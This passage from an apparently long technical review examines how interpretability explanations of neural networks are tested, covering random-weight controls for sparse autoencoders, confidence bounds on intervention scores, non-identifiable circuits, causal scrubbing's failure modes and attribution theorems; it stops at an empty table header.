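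For each version, Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual stream at several layers, using 100 million tokens of web text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as its input had numbers, and 32 of them could be active at once. The researchers used the language model Llama-3.1-70B to write labels for 100 features per autoencoder, and then as the judge in a fuzzing test of those labels.

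In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained network and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the labels for the random versions scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random networks narrowed as model size increased. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of trained and random networks about equally well in many settings. The share of the loss recovered, a common measure, was not useful for the comparison because a random network predicts text very badly with or without the autoencoder.

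The labelling scores also depended little on the quality of the autoencoder. On the model with 1 billion parameters, Heap and colleagues tried an autoencoder with only twice as many features as inputs and four features active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much less accurately, but its labels scored about the same.

The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens:

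H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. A feature active on only one token has an entropy H of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers respond to meanings that many words share. In the random versions, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

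One feature in a random 6.9-billion-parameter model was most active on "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label described people or entities with authority over something. Another was active on "trainers", whether the word meant coaches, simulators or shoes. In the random versions, features that responded to more tokens tended to score lower. The trained model also had features that responded to many different tokens and still scored well, but the average score did not show this difference.

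### Replies and related experiments

Earlier comparisons had favoured trained networks. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, which fits the wider gap in small models. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case. A rare concept often has its own rare word, which even a random network keeps distinct. In a record of a chess game, however, no single symbol stands for a knight fork.

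A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* accepts the results but attributes them partly to the labelling procedure, and finds it unsurprising that autoencoders learn features of the data rather than of the model. Heap and colleagues take a similar view of the scores. They originally titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the current title shifts the emphasis to the metrics. They don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained networks. Their experiment also doesn't rule out small differences in the average scores, because they labelled only 100 features per autoencoder and measured the variation between random seeds only on the smallest model.

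In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B while holding part of each one at or near its random starting values. In the version that did best, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. This version scored 0.87 for labels, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder, and on a test of editing facts it scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

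The constraint is fairly loose, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with a direction it was originally orthogonal to. With the directions completely frozen, the autoencoder explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 79% for the looser version and 85% for a normal one. When Korznikov and colleagues instead froze the weights that determine when each feature is active, only about 30% of the features got label scores above 0.7. So the experiment is strong evidence that the usual scores detect little of what the last part of training adds, but weaker evidence that random features would be good enough.

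They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. This is more direct evidence against relying on reconstruction, because the true features are known.

### Choosing a control

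A comparison provides information only about what the control removes. Méloux and colleagues list several controls and advise researchers to report which one they used. The questions in this table are based on what each control changes.

| Control | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Would the method find this without any training? |
| Random layers above trained embeddings | Did the layers add anything to what the embeddings already contained? |
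| One re-initialised block in a trained network | Does the finding depend on what that block learned? |
| Randomly rotated activations | Is there anything special about these particular neurons? |
| Partly trained checkpoints | Did the finding appear along with the ability it is meant to explain? |
| Shuffled labels | Could the method fit labels that have nothing to do with the inputs? |

Some controls are useless for some methods. For example, rotating the activations preserves all the information a linear probe can use, so an ordinary linear probe will do equally well before and after. Rotation is, however, a good control for the claim that individual neurons are unusually easy to interpret, because it replaces each neuron with a mixture of many.

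The random weights in a comparison network can be the original starting weights or weights randomized to match the scale of the trained ones. In experiments by Heap and colleagues, the scale-matched networks gave results closer to the trained network's. A researcher who used only the starting weights might attribute a difference to learned features when the scale of the weights caused it.

Random networks of the same design also resemble one another. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) measured how much vision networks agree about which inputs are close together. Two random networks of the same design had an average overlap of 0.83, while a trained and a random network had an overlap of only 0.19. Training therefore changes much that an average label score may not reflect. The similarity between random networks also affects significance tests. If 100 random versions all score nearly the same,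 a trained network can beat them all by a trivial margin and still get a low p-value, so researchers should report the size of the difference as well.

These controls rarely require enough computation to justify skipping them. Méloux and colleagues point out that several need no retraining of the network and at most one extra run per input.

### When a hit on a random network is correct

An explanation of a random network can be true, because such a network can extract useful features without training. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) reviews work showing this for image networks. In one early result, a simple readout from a random one-layer network performed about as well as fully trained networks on some vision tasks.

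Heap and colleagues show with a small model why sparse features can survive random weights. Suppose an input x combines a few active features z, each with its own direction in the matrix D, plus some noise e:

x = Dz + e

Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + We

The same features are still active, and only their directions and the noise have changed, so an autoencoder may recover them from the output. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues found in some experiments that random layers with such steps made activations easier to describe with a few features than the inputs were. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or create it.

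This objection holds for claims about what information is present. "This feature is active on the token 'Stark'" can be true of a random network, and new text containing "Stark" can refute it. The claim "A linear probe can read parts of speech from this layer" is also legitimate. Méloux and colleagues agree that layers that fail their test may still contain such information, much of which comes from the embeddings and persists through random layers.

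The objection doesn't support the claim that the network *learned* the feature, or that a layer *computes* it from something simpler. Both claims predict a difference between trained and random networks, so finding none counts against them. The objection also doesn't support the claim that a network uses an algorithm to do a task if the network can't do that task.

Comparison with a random network is still a weak test, as Méloux and colleagues say. The sentiment neuron arose through training, but the network could label sentiment almost as well without it. To show that a network uses what it has learned, researchers need interventions, and intervention scores have their own statistical problem.

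### How many swaps are enough

An interchange intervention accuracy of 92% is normally an average over a sample of swaps, and another sample would give a slightly different figure. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the score as an estimate of the average over all the inputs and interventions that a claim covers. For scores between 0 and 1 and a fixed number n of independent tests, a standard bound gives the margin of error:

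margin = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 swaps, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points. An observed accuracy of 92% is then compatible with a true accuracy of 88%, so it doesn't establish that the true accuracy is at least 90%.

The bound assumes that the researcher chose n in advance. People often look at the results after 100 swaps, then after 500, and stop when the score looks good. Each look is another chance to be fooled, much as each voxel was for the salmon's scanner. Asiaee's remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at *every* step. The simplest version divides the 5% risk among all possible stopping points, giving the nth a share of

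δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These shares add up to δ however long the experiment continues, but using them widens the margin after 1,000 swaps to about 9.5 points instead of 4.3.

In a second version, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money for each possible true accuracy m and bets repeatedly against m at odds that would be fair if m were correct. If m is correct, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the researcher can reject any m for which the gambler reaches 20. This narrows the interval much faster when the scores vary little.

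Asiaee tested both versions on simplified copies of a network that reads handwritten digits. One copy kept 256 of the 512 neurons in a layer and agreed with the original after about 99% of swaps when each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped. The betting method needed 64 tests to establish at least 90% agreement, while the simpler method needed 1,141. When each neuron had a 50% chance of being swapped, agreement fell to 69%. A claim that the copy "matches the network under interventions" is therefore incomplete without a description of how the researcher chooses the interventions.

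Asiaee measured how much of GPT-2 Small's normal behaviour on indirect object identification returned after restoring the activations of a few attention heads. A circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2%, and a circuit of three recovered 96.4%. After 2,000 tests, the simpler statistical method had a margin of error of about 7 points, far too wide to distinguish the two circuits, while the betting method's margin was about half a point.

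Researchers can also search for failures without biasing the estimate. They sample interventions they suspect will fail more often, then weight each result by the intervention's intended probability divided by the probability with which they sampled it. If a type of swap should make up 1% of the tests but makes up 10%, each of those results gets a weight of one tenth. In the digit experiment, this raised the number of tests needed to certify the best copy from 64 to 131, so the method is better suited to finding counterexamples than to confirming high scores.

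Anyone who scans many components and reports the best one needs the correction for multiple comparisons that was missing from the salmon study. The simplest method divides the accepted risk of a false positive by the number of candidates. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small, an overall risk of 5% allows about 0.035% per head.

Asiaee says these guarantees cover only the estimate and don't show that an explanation captures the causal structure of interest. With enough swaps, the method could certify that an alignment map matches an untrained Pythia model almost perfectly. Certifying the difference between the trained and untrained scores would be more informative, and researchers can use the same intervals to do this if they run matching tests on both networks.

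## Several incompatible explanations that pass the same test

A trained network can match an explanation on thousands of swaps far more closely than a random network does, and still match a rival explanation just as well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give an example. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) analysed the same algorithmic task, and each group produced what looked like a valid explanation of the same model, but the mechanisms they described are inconsistent with each other.

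### When evidence singles out one explanation

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough evidence of the available kind would determine it. Suppose a machine multiplies its input by a and then by b. Measuring inputs and outputs, however many times, reveals the product ab but not the separate values, since 2 × 3 and 1 × 6 give the same results. An explanation of a network is identifiable if the available evidence distinguishes it from its rivals.

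In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues make this precise. Researchers choose a set of questions about the network, a set of admissible explanations and a measure of error, D. Each explanation e then has an average error over the questions q:

L(e) = average of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e predicts)

The explanation is identifiable if only one e has the lowest L, ignoring unimportant differences such as the order of a list of features. Identifiability depends on the questions and the candidate explanations as well as the network.

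Sometimes a test fails to single out one explanation because there is too little evidence. For example, many probes may fit the same 1,000 sentences but disagree on others. Méloux and colleagues call this underspecification, and its main remedy is to allow fewer or simpler explanations. They call it overdetermination when the network contains several pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour. Simplicity may not help then, because the competing explanations can be equally simple. Researchers need to ask different questions, usually with more targeted interventions.

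### Two pathways, either of which is enough

A minimal example from the same paper has an input X that is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. To test a proposed circuit by ablation, a researcher sets every node outside it to 0 and checks the output. A further test sets X to 0 and forces one node to 1. If the circuit is the whole explanation, forcing a node outside it should not change the output.

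| Proposed circuit | Output with all other nodes at 0 | Prediction for X = 0, A forced to 1 | Prediction for X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nodes | Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | Same as X | 1 | 0 |
| B | Same as X | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | Same as X | 1 | 1 |
| *Actual network* | *Same as X* | *1* | *1* |

Ablation rules out only the circuit with no nodes. The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B both pass, although they place the mechanism in different parts of the network. Forcing the nodes rules out every circuit except the one that contains both. Ablating one node at a time would be even more misleading, because removing either node leaves the output unchanged, which suggests that neither matters.

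If at least one explanation answers every question exactly, adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that do. Here the interventions to add are obvious. But in a large network, a redundant pathway might operate only in some contexts, and Méloux and colleagues consider it an open problem to find the interventions that would reveal it.

### Every explanation of a very small network

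Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They looked for explanations made of logic gates, using two strategies that are common in the field. One starts with circuits:

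1. List every subnetwork and run it alone, with everything else removed.
2. Keep those that compute XOR perfectly on the test data.
3. For each neuron in a surviving circuit, find every way to divide its activations into 0s and 1s so that it acts as a logic gate on the neurons that feed it.
4. Count each complete assignment of gates as one explanation.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm, such as "at least one input is 1, and not both". The researchers tested its intermediate values against every group of neurons and kept the matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

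The search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 gate assignments each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. For the other strategy, the researchers tried only two algorithms, and both matched the network, in a total of 159 ways.

A second XOR network shows why there are so many explanations. In one of its circuits, a neuron's activation falls as more of the inputs are 1. If we count activations above 0.321 as 1, the neuron computes "neither input is 1", but if we lower the threshold to −0.003, it computes "not both inputs are 1". Either threshold works with suitable gates elsewhere in the circuit, and this circuit alone has 24 assignments of gates. Some of these differ only by a redundant step in the logic, so the 45,543 explanations are not all substantially different mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they contain different algorithms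 or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the other strategy. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one gate assignment. The counts for the strategy that starts with circuits are underestimates because the researchers skipped the larger circuits in this experiment.

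Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Large models learn many tasks, so they may also have fewer explanations. But the researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

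Many incompatible circuits remained even when the researchers selected for both accuracy and small size. They also doubt that size should always decide which explanation to accept. If two quite different explanations both work, a single extra node is a poor reason to reject the larger one.

### Effects that cancel or hide each other

Economists and medical researchers can rarely identify a causal effect from data alone, so they add assumptions under which the data determine the effect, for example, that one patient's treatment doesn't change another patient's outcome. Conclusions from ablations and swaps also depend on assumptions.

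The larger parts of a network that appear in an explanation may not be separable, meaning that changing one can change what the others do. Researchers commonly assume that mechanisms are separable, and this is true of a network's weights, because changing an activation doesn't alter any weight. But suppose one part adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a backup part adds 2 only when the first is inactive. Ablating the first part lowers the score by 1, ablating the backup has no effect, and ablating both lowers the score by 3, so researchers couldn't predict the joint effect from the two separate ones.

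McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that ablating apparently important components of a language model can leave its behaviour unchanged because other pathways compensate, according to Méloux and colleagues. McGrath's team named this the hydra effect, and researchers also call it self-repair. Simpler redundancy is also common. Pruning studies suggest that only a fraction of a trained network's neurons and connections are critical to its performance.

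Another assumption is that effects do not cancel. Suppose y = 2a + b, and b = −2a. Raising a by 1 adds 2 to y directly and subtracts 2 through b, so y stays the same. Holding b fixed would reveal the direct effect. Causes can also mask each other, as in the two-node example, where changing A can't affect the output while B is 1. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a part is unused, which limits how well ablation can expose parasite features.

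An explanation that leaves out part of a network implies that this part doesn't matter to the behaviour, which researchers can test by disturbing it. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than 30 measures of validity on systems with known explanations, including a gas, a predator-prey ecosystem and a computer processor. They also made invalid versions of the explanations. In six controlled tests, interchange intervention accuracy detected only two of the faults, while a new measure that also disturbs the omitted parts detected all six. In the two-node example, such a test would reject the circuit with only B, because forcing the omitted node A to 1 changes the output. The researchers acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived alignment map could still pass.

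### Stating assumptions and matching claims to evidence

Each interpretability method has its own assumptions. The table gives four of the assumptions listed in *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), each with an observation that would count against it.

| Method | Assumption | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping activations | The swap doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway | The effect disappears when later neurons stay within their normal range |
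| Sparse autoencoders | The features are the network's own units and not one of many possible sets | An autoencoder of a different size finds different features |
| Ablating a concept | The ablation removes all the information about the concept | A new probe can still read the concept |
| Searching for an alignment map | The search finds real matches | It finds equally good matches in random networks |

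There is already evidence against the assumption about sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one.

Lin and Liu checked whether ten papers from four lines of research stated such assumptions. None had a section on them, although six discussed them in part. Five papers used a good score, such as a circuit's accuracy, to support a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three did so in part. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, clearly separated the score from the assumptions.

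The audit is limited evidence about the field as a whole because Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately. They also report that none of a further 30 papers had a section on assumptions, but the two people who classified these papers saw only basic details such as the title and abstract, so they were unlikely to find one. The two classifiers agreed in only 57% of cases on how much a paper disclosed.

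Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy for identifying the cause, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. These disclosures give a vague statement about "the mechanism" some empirical content, because readers know what would undermine it, but they don't eliminate any rival explanation by themselves.

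Another paper titled *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often claim more than their kind of evidence supports. It distinguishes evidence about associations, about interventions, and about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Its main example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Question it leaves open |
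|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict refusal | A probe can read refusal from this layer | Does the layer cause refusal, or does something earlier cause both? |
| Changing the activations changes the refusal rate | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | Is this the only mechanism, and will the change work on new attacks? |
| For one prompt that the model wrongly answered, a certain change would have led to refusal | The change would have worked on that run | Would it work on other prompts? |

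Joshi and colleagues warn that claims about what would have happened are largely unverifiable without controlled data. This seems too pessimistic when the change to the activations is fully specified, since researchers can rerun the same prompt with that change. The warning applies better to claims like "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful." Many different changes to the activations might count as recognising the harm, and the claim leaves open which one to make.

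### Choosing by explanatory virtues

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi generalise this into a list of explanatory virtues, properties that they regard as signs of truth. They consider three of these most important for choosing between explanations: simplicity, success on data that was unavailable when someone devised the explanation, and being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

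log P(data | E) − k(E)

Here P(data | E) is the probability that explanation E assigns to the data, and k(E) is the explanation's complexity. An added exception has to improve the fit more than it increases the complexity. If someone defends the claim that a neuron responds to French by adding a separate exception for each stray activation, those exceptions will often fail this test.

These virtues don't always narrow the choice to one explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. One can count the entities in an explanation, the bits needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest program that produces it. For example, a circuit of ten neurons with identical weights has more entities than a circuit of six neurons with unrelated weights, but it may take fewer bits to describe. Whether an explanation is hard to vary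 depends only on how it compares with close variants of itself, so two very different explanations can both qualify.

In the two-node example, even a perfect measure of simplicity could not decide between the circuit containing only A and the circuit containing only B. Exchanging A and B turns one circuit into the other but leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats the two nodes alike must rank the circuits equally, as Méloux and colleagues prove. Simplicity is also a bad guide here because it favours both of these minimal circuits over the larger circuit, the only one that predicts every intervention correctly.

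### Explanations as tools for stated questions

Another response is to stop looking for a single true explanation. On a pragmatic view, explanations of networks are tools for prediction and control, and two of them can be equally good. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues favour this view, provided that researchers state which questions an explanation is meant to answer. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report all of them, for example as "either pathway suffices".

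The questions matter because explanations that agree on one set can disagree on another. In the example, either minimal circuit can be used to predict the output, but disabling A doesn't turn off the behaviour, which continues through B.

Researchers can make an exact explanation unique by excluding competing explanations from the list of candidates, so Méloux and colleagues want them to report such restrictions as assumptions. Keeping only the questions that suit a favourite explanation can't make it unique, because removing questions never reduces the number of explanations that answer the rest perfectly.

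The pragmatic view may not satisfy realists, who think that a network follows one particular algorithm and want to know which. But realists have even more reason to care about identifiability, because evidence that fits several algorithms equally well can't show that they have found the right one.

### Proving uniqueness under added conditions

Some methods provably recover a unique answer under certain conditions. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of examples that differ in one or more concepts. Under the method's assumptions, its features match the concepts that vary, except for their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't separate them. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.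 A proof of uniqueness therefore helps only if the data contain the right variation, which may be hard to check.

A more recent theorem concerns concepts that occupy a block of several features. Two trained models may use different coordinates inside the same block, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (October 2026) shows when they still support the same explanations. The theorem covers explanations in which each concept depends on one block and interventions set whole blocks. Every such explanation remains valid if researchers change the coordinates within each block in any reversible way and then rearrange them, as long as they keep track of which coordinates belong together. Any other reversible change invalidates at least one of these explanations.

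Suppose two binary features, x1 and x2, each form a block and represent one concept. We replace them with y1, which is 1 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1, and y2, which equals x2. The new description contains the same information, but the first concept now depends on both features, so the features no longer correspond to the concepts one by one. In the old description, an experimenter could set the first concept to 0 by setting x1 to 0. In the new one, the experimenter has to copy y2 into y1, so the right value for y1 depends on the input.

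The theorem shows that explanations which differ only inside the blocks are not real rivals. But it assumes the blocks, the concepts and the match between them, so it doesn't prove that evidence from a network would lead everyone to the same blocks. The paper's experiment was small and used artificial data. Only four of ten autoencoders reproduced the data well enough to be included. Interventions designed on a reference model transferred to those four with small errors.

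### What the surviving explanations share

Evidence may rule out many explanations without singling out one. With unrestricted alignment maps, every algorithm that meets the assumptions of the 2025 theorem matches the network, so a match excludes almost nothing. The exhaustive searches excluded many candidates. For the second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR, and only four matched. A network of this shape has 9,625 subnetworks that use both inputs and have no dead ends. In the search for circuits, 59 passed, less than 1% of that number.

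The four formulas are also closely related, since all of them combine the same two facts: whether both inputs are 1 and whether at least one is. Two of the formulas differ only in where "not" appears, and the other two repeat the second fact redundantly. The researchers found 12 ways to place the four formulas in the network. All 12 assign "both inputs are 1", or its negation, to the same neuron. They differ in how they use two other neurons, either of which can represent "at least one input is 1", and some also differ in which neuron of the next layer they use.

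A researcher who published just one of the 12 as the network's mechanism would be claiming more than the evidence supports. The claim that one particular neuron records whether both inputs are 1 is much safer, because it holds under every formula that passed the swaps. It also has empirical content, since the swaps could have supported a formula without that value or shown that the value was in another neuron. Its main weakness is that the candidates included only formulas with up to three levels of "and", "or" and "not", and a longer formula might match the network in a different way.

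## Scoring an explanation by proof, resampling or length

A numerical score may distinguish between explanations that pass the same yes-or-no test. Researchers have proposed scoring an explanation by how well the network performs after random replacements, how much the explanation shortens a proof, or how many bits it saves. Most of these scores rely on an assumption about what can vary independently, and training often makes that assumption false.

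### Making every swap the hypothesis allows

In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, introduced a score for hypotheses about which parts of a network carry which information. The researcher supplies a dataset, a measure of the behaviour to explain (usually the loss), and a diagram of the proposed computation that matches each step to a part of the network.

Suppose the input is three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A records whether the first number is above 3, part B records whether the second is, and part D records whether at least one of them is. Part C and the third number don't matter. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number above 3, so A's activation on one should be as good as its activation on the other. C's activation can come from any input at all. Causal scrubbing makes all such swaps at once:

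1. Draw a reference input from the dataset.
2. Start at the output. For each part that feeds it and has a role in the hypothesis, draw another input on which that role has the same value.
3. For the parts that have no role, draw any input.
4. Work backwards in the same way through the parts that feed those parts.
5. Run the network with all these replacements, and average the loss over many reference inputs.

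The result is a percentage:

loss recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − original loss)

The random loss is the network's loss when the correct answers are shuffled. Redwood prefers to replace a part's activation with one from another input, rather than with zero or an average, because the hypothesis is only that the part carries no relevant information. Using zero also removes everything else about the activation, including its usual size.

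One test used a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The researchers proposed that three attention heads pass the important information to the output, and added two more detailed claims about how those heads obtain it. The hypothesis recovered 88% or 84% of the loss with only one of the detailed claims, depending on which was included, and 72% with both. Such a drop is normal, because a more specific hypothesis allows more swaps. A hypothesis that allows no swaps would score 100% and explain nothing, so the percentage is meaningful only alongside the list of swaps.

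Another test concerned induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" predicts B after the next A. The standard account recovered only 35%. The score rose to 86% after the researchers let information flow through additional paths, for example by having a head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one. Because they revised the hypothesis in response to its score, the 86% is weaker evidence for it.

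Causal abstraction uses interchange interventions to compare the network's output with the algorithm's, whereas causal scrubbing checks only that performance stays the same. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions* shows that each approach accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects.

### Opposite errors that cancel

A false hypothesis can recover 100% of the loss. In an example from *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, the task is to add up a list of numbers whose last entry is always −1 or +1. The network adds them all but then adds 2 by mistake, so its error is always 2. According to the hypothesis, the network ignores the last number, which is false. Scrubbing therefore replaces that number at random:

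| Last number in the list | Number swapped in | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | 4 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | 2 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average error is still 2. Shuffled answers give an error of 6, so the loss recovered is (6 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 100%.

Comparing the errors case by case reveals the fault, because the individual errors change by 1 on average. But it also penalises a hypothesis for failing to reproduce random noise in the network, which researchers may not want to explain. They can instead let a critic choose the worst swap that the hypothesis allows. In the example, the critic would always swap in +1, which raises the average error to 3 and lowers the score to 75%.

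The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a false hypothesis that makes a model look better than it is. The model plays a guessing game with two equally common types of round. In an easy round, a right answer scores 2 points and a wrong one −1. In a hard round, the scores are 10 and −20. "I don't know" always scores 0. The model can only guess, so it guesses in easy rounds, passes in hard ones, and averages 0.25 points. The false hypothesis is that the model gives the correct answer in hard rounds. To scrub a hard round, the algorithm looks for another input with the same proposed output, and half the time it finds an easy round in which the model guessed that answer. The scrubbed model then scores 10 points. Its overall average rises to about 2.6, although the model cannot work out the answer. A score so far above the original would look suspicious, but in a larger hypothesis the gain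 could offset the loss from a serious omission.

Causal scrubbing would be a safe test if ignoring a correlation could only make a network perform worse. Trained networks violate this assumption in at least two ways. Some contain parts that suppress a rule of thumb when it doesn't apply, and on a dataset where the rule always applies, scrubbing those parts improves performance. Networks also contain noise from overlapping features. If two parts each contribute half of the same error, sampling their activations from different inputs halves the variance of the total error.

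As a remedy, Redwood proposed letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis to see whether the score changes, but the researchers could not make this work when the adversary described the network in an incompatible form. They suspect that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation. In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one of the method's developers suggested treating the score as a check on a single strong prediction. Passing is limited evidence, because a false hypothesis can make a true prediction, but a clear failure shows that part of the hypothesis is wrong.

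It is less clear how large a failure must be to matter. A few months after Redwood Research published the method, one of the method's developers wrote that they no longer knew what the percentages meant. Buck Shlegeris, another developer, still considers it the most reasonable measure of its kind, but he concluded from the results that faithful explanations are infeasible for anything beyond toy models. Redwood abandoned interpretability soon afterwards. A commenter who had applied the method to earlier work on modular arithmetic replied that those explanations held up well, which is consistent with Shlegeris's conclusion because modular arithmetic is a toy task.

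### Removing inputs one at a time

An attribution method takes a network, one input and a baseline, such as a blank image, and gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. It does not describe what happens inside the network. Many of these methods satisfy two axioms. *Completeness* requires the contributions to add up to the difference between the network's output on the input and its output on the baseline. *Linearity* requires that if one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

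The Shapley value satisfies both. It adds the parts of the input one by one, in every possible order, and averages the change each part makes. Suppose a network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, with 0 as the baseline, and both are now 1.

| The network outputs 1 if | Contributions of x1 and x2 | Output after x1 changes to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| both inputs are 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| at least one input is 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |

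The two networks have identical attributions, but changing x1 affects the output of only one of them. The claim "x1 contributed 0.5" therefore doesn't predict what happens when x1 changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, journal version 2024). If the class of possible models is rich enough, then any attribution value from a complete and linear method is compatible with the model's output either rising or falling at the input being explained. Suppose a model rates loan applications on income alone, and gives an applicant 0.7 compared with 0.2 for the baseline income. By completeness, the applicant's income must get an attribution of 0.5. But the rating might still be rising at that income, or it might have peaked just below it and be falling. Someone who sees only the attribution can do no better than guess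 whether a slightly higher income would raise the rating.

The theorem depends on the models being able to bend in this way. If the researcher knows that the loan model is a straight line, the attribution does reveal its slope. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem is worse than this, since linear attributions also fail for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It also proves that attributions to groups of inputs can represent these functions.

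Correlated inputs also cast doubt on the idea of removing an input. A method that changes age while keeping work experience fixed will run the network on cases such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience. No such person exists, so training has done little to determine the network's output.

Logic-based explanations do not use averages. A *minimal reason* for an output is a set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are, but no longer does if any value is removed. For the network that needs both inputs, the only minimal reason is x1 = 1 together with x2 = 1. For the other network, either value is a minimal reason by itself, so these explanations distinguish the two networks. They are also testable, because a single input that keeps the listed values but changes the output would refute them.

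The weak point is the condition "however the other inputs vary". Suppose a lender approves anyone aged at least 21 with at least five years of work, and nobody can start work before 16. Among real applicants, five years of work is enough for approval, because it implies the age. If the inputs vary freely, the minimal reason must also include the age, because the test then covers impossible applicants, such as a 12-year-old with five years of work. Restricting the test to realistic inputs gives a shorter reason but requires a definition of "realistic", and nobody has a complete one for photographs or text.

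### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A minimal reason guarantees only one output, so Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for guarantees about a network's accuracy over all its inputs. They turned explanations into programs that read the weights and return a lower bound on the accuracy. They proved that each program's bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. They scored each explanation by how close its bound comes to the true accuracy and how many arithmetic operations its program needs.

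A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee here, because the proof also holds for networks that the explanation doesn't fit. For those networks, the program returns a bound too low to be useful. The explanation's empirical content is the prediction that a short program will return a high bound for this particular network.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP layers, and they averaged 99.92% accuracy. Their explanation is that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The network's other paths, such as the direct one from input to output, contribute very little.

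Without an explanation, the only proof is to run the network on all 16.8 million sequences. The next proof in the table uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average, so if the network is right on certain extreme sequences, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on mixtures of them. The shorter proofs use the rest of the explanation.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
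|---|---|---|
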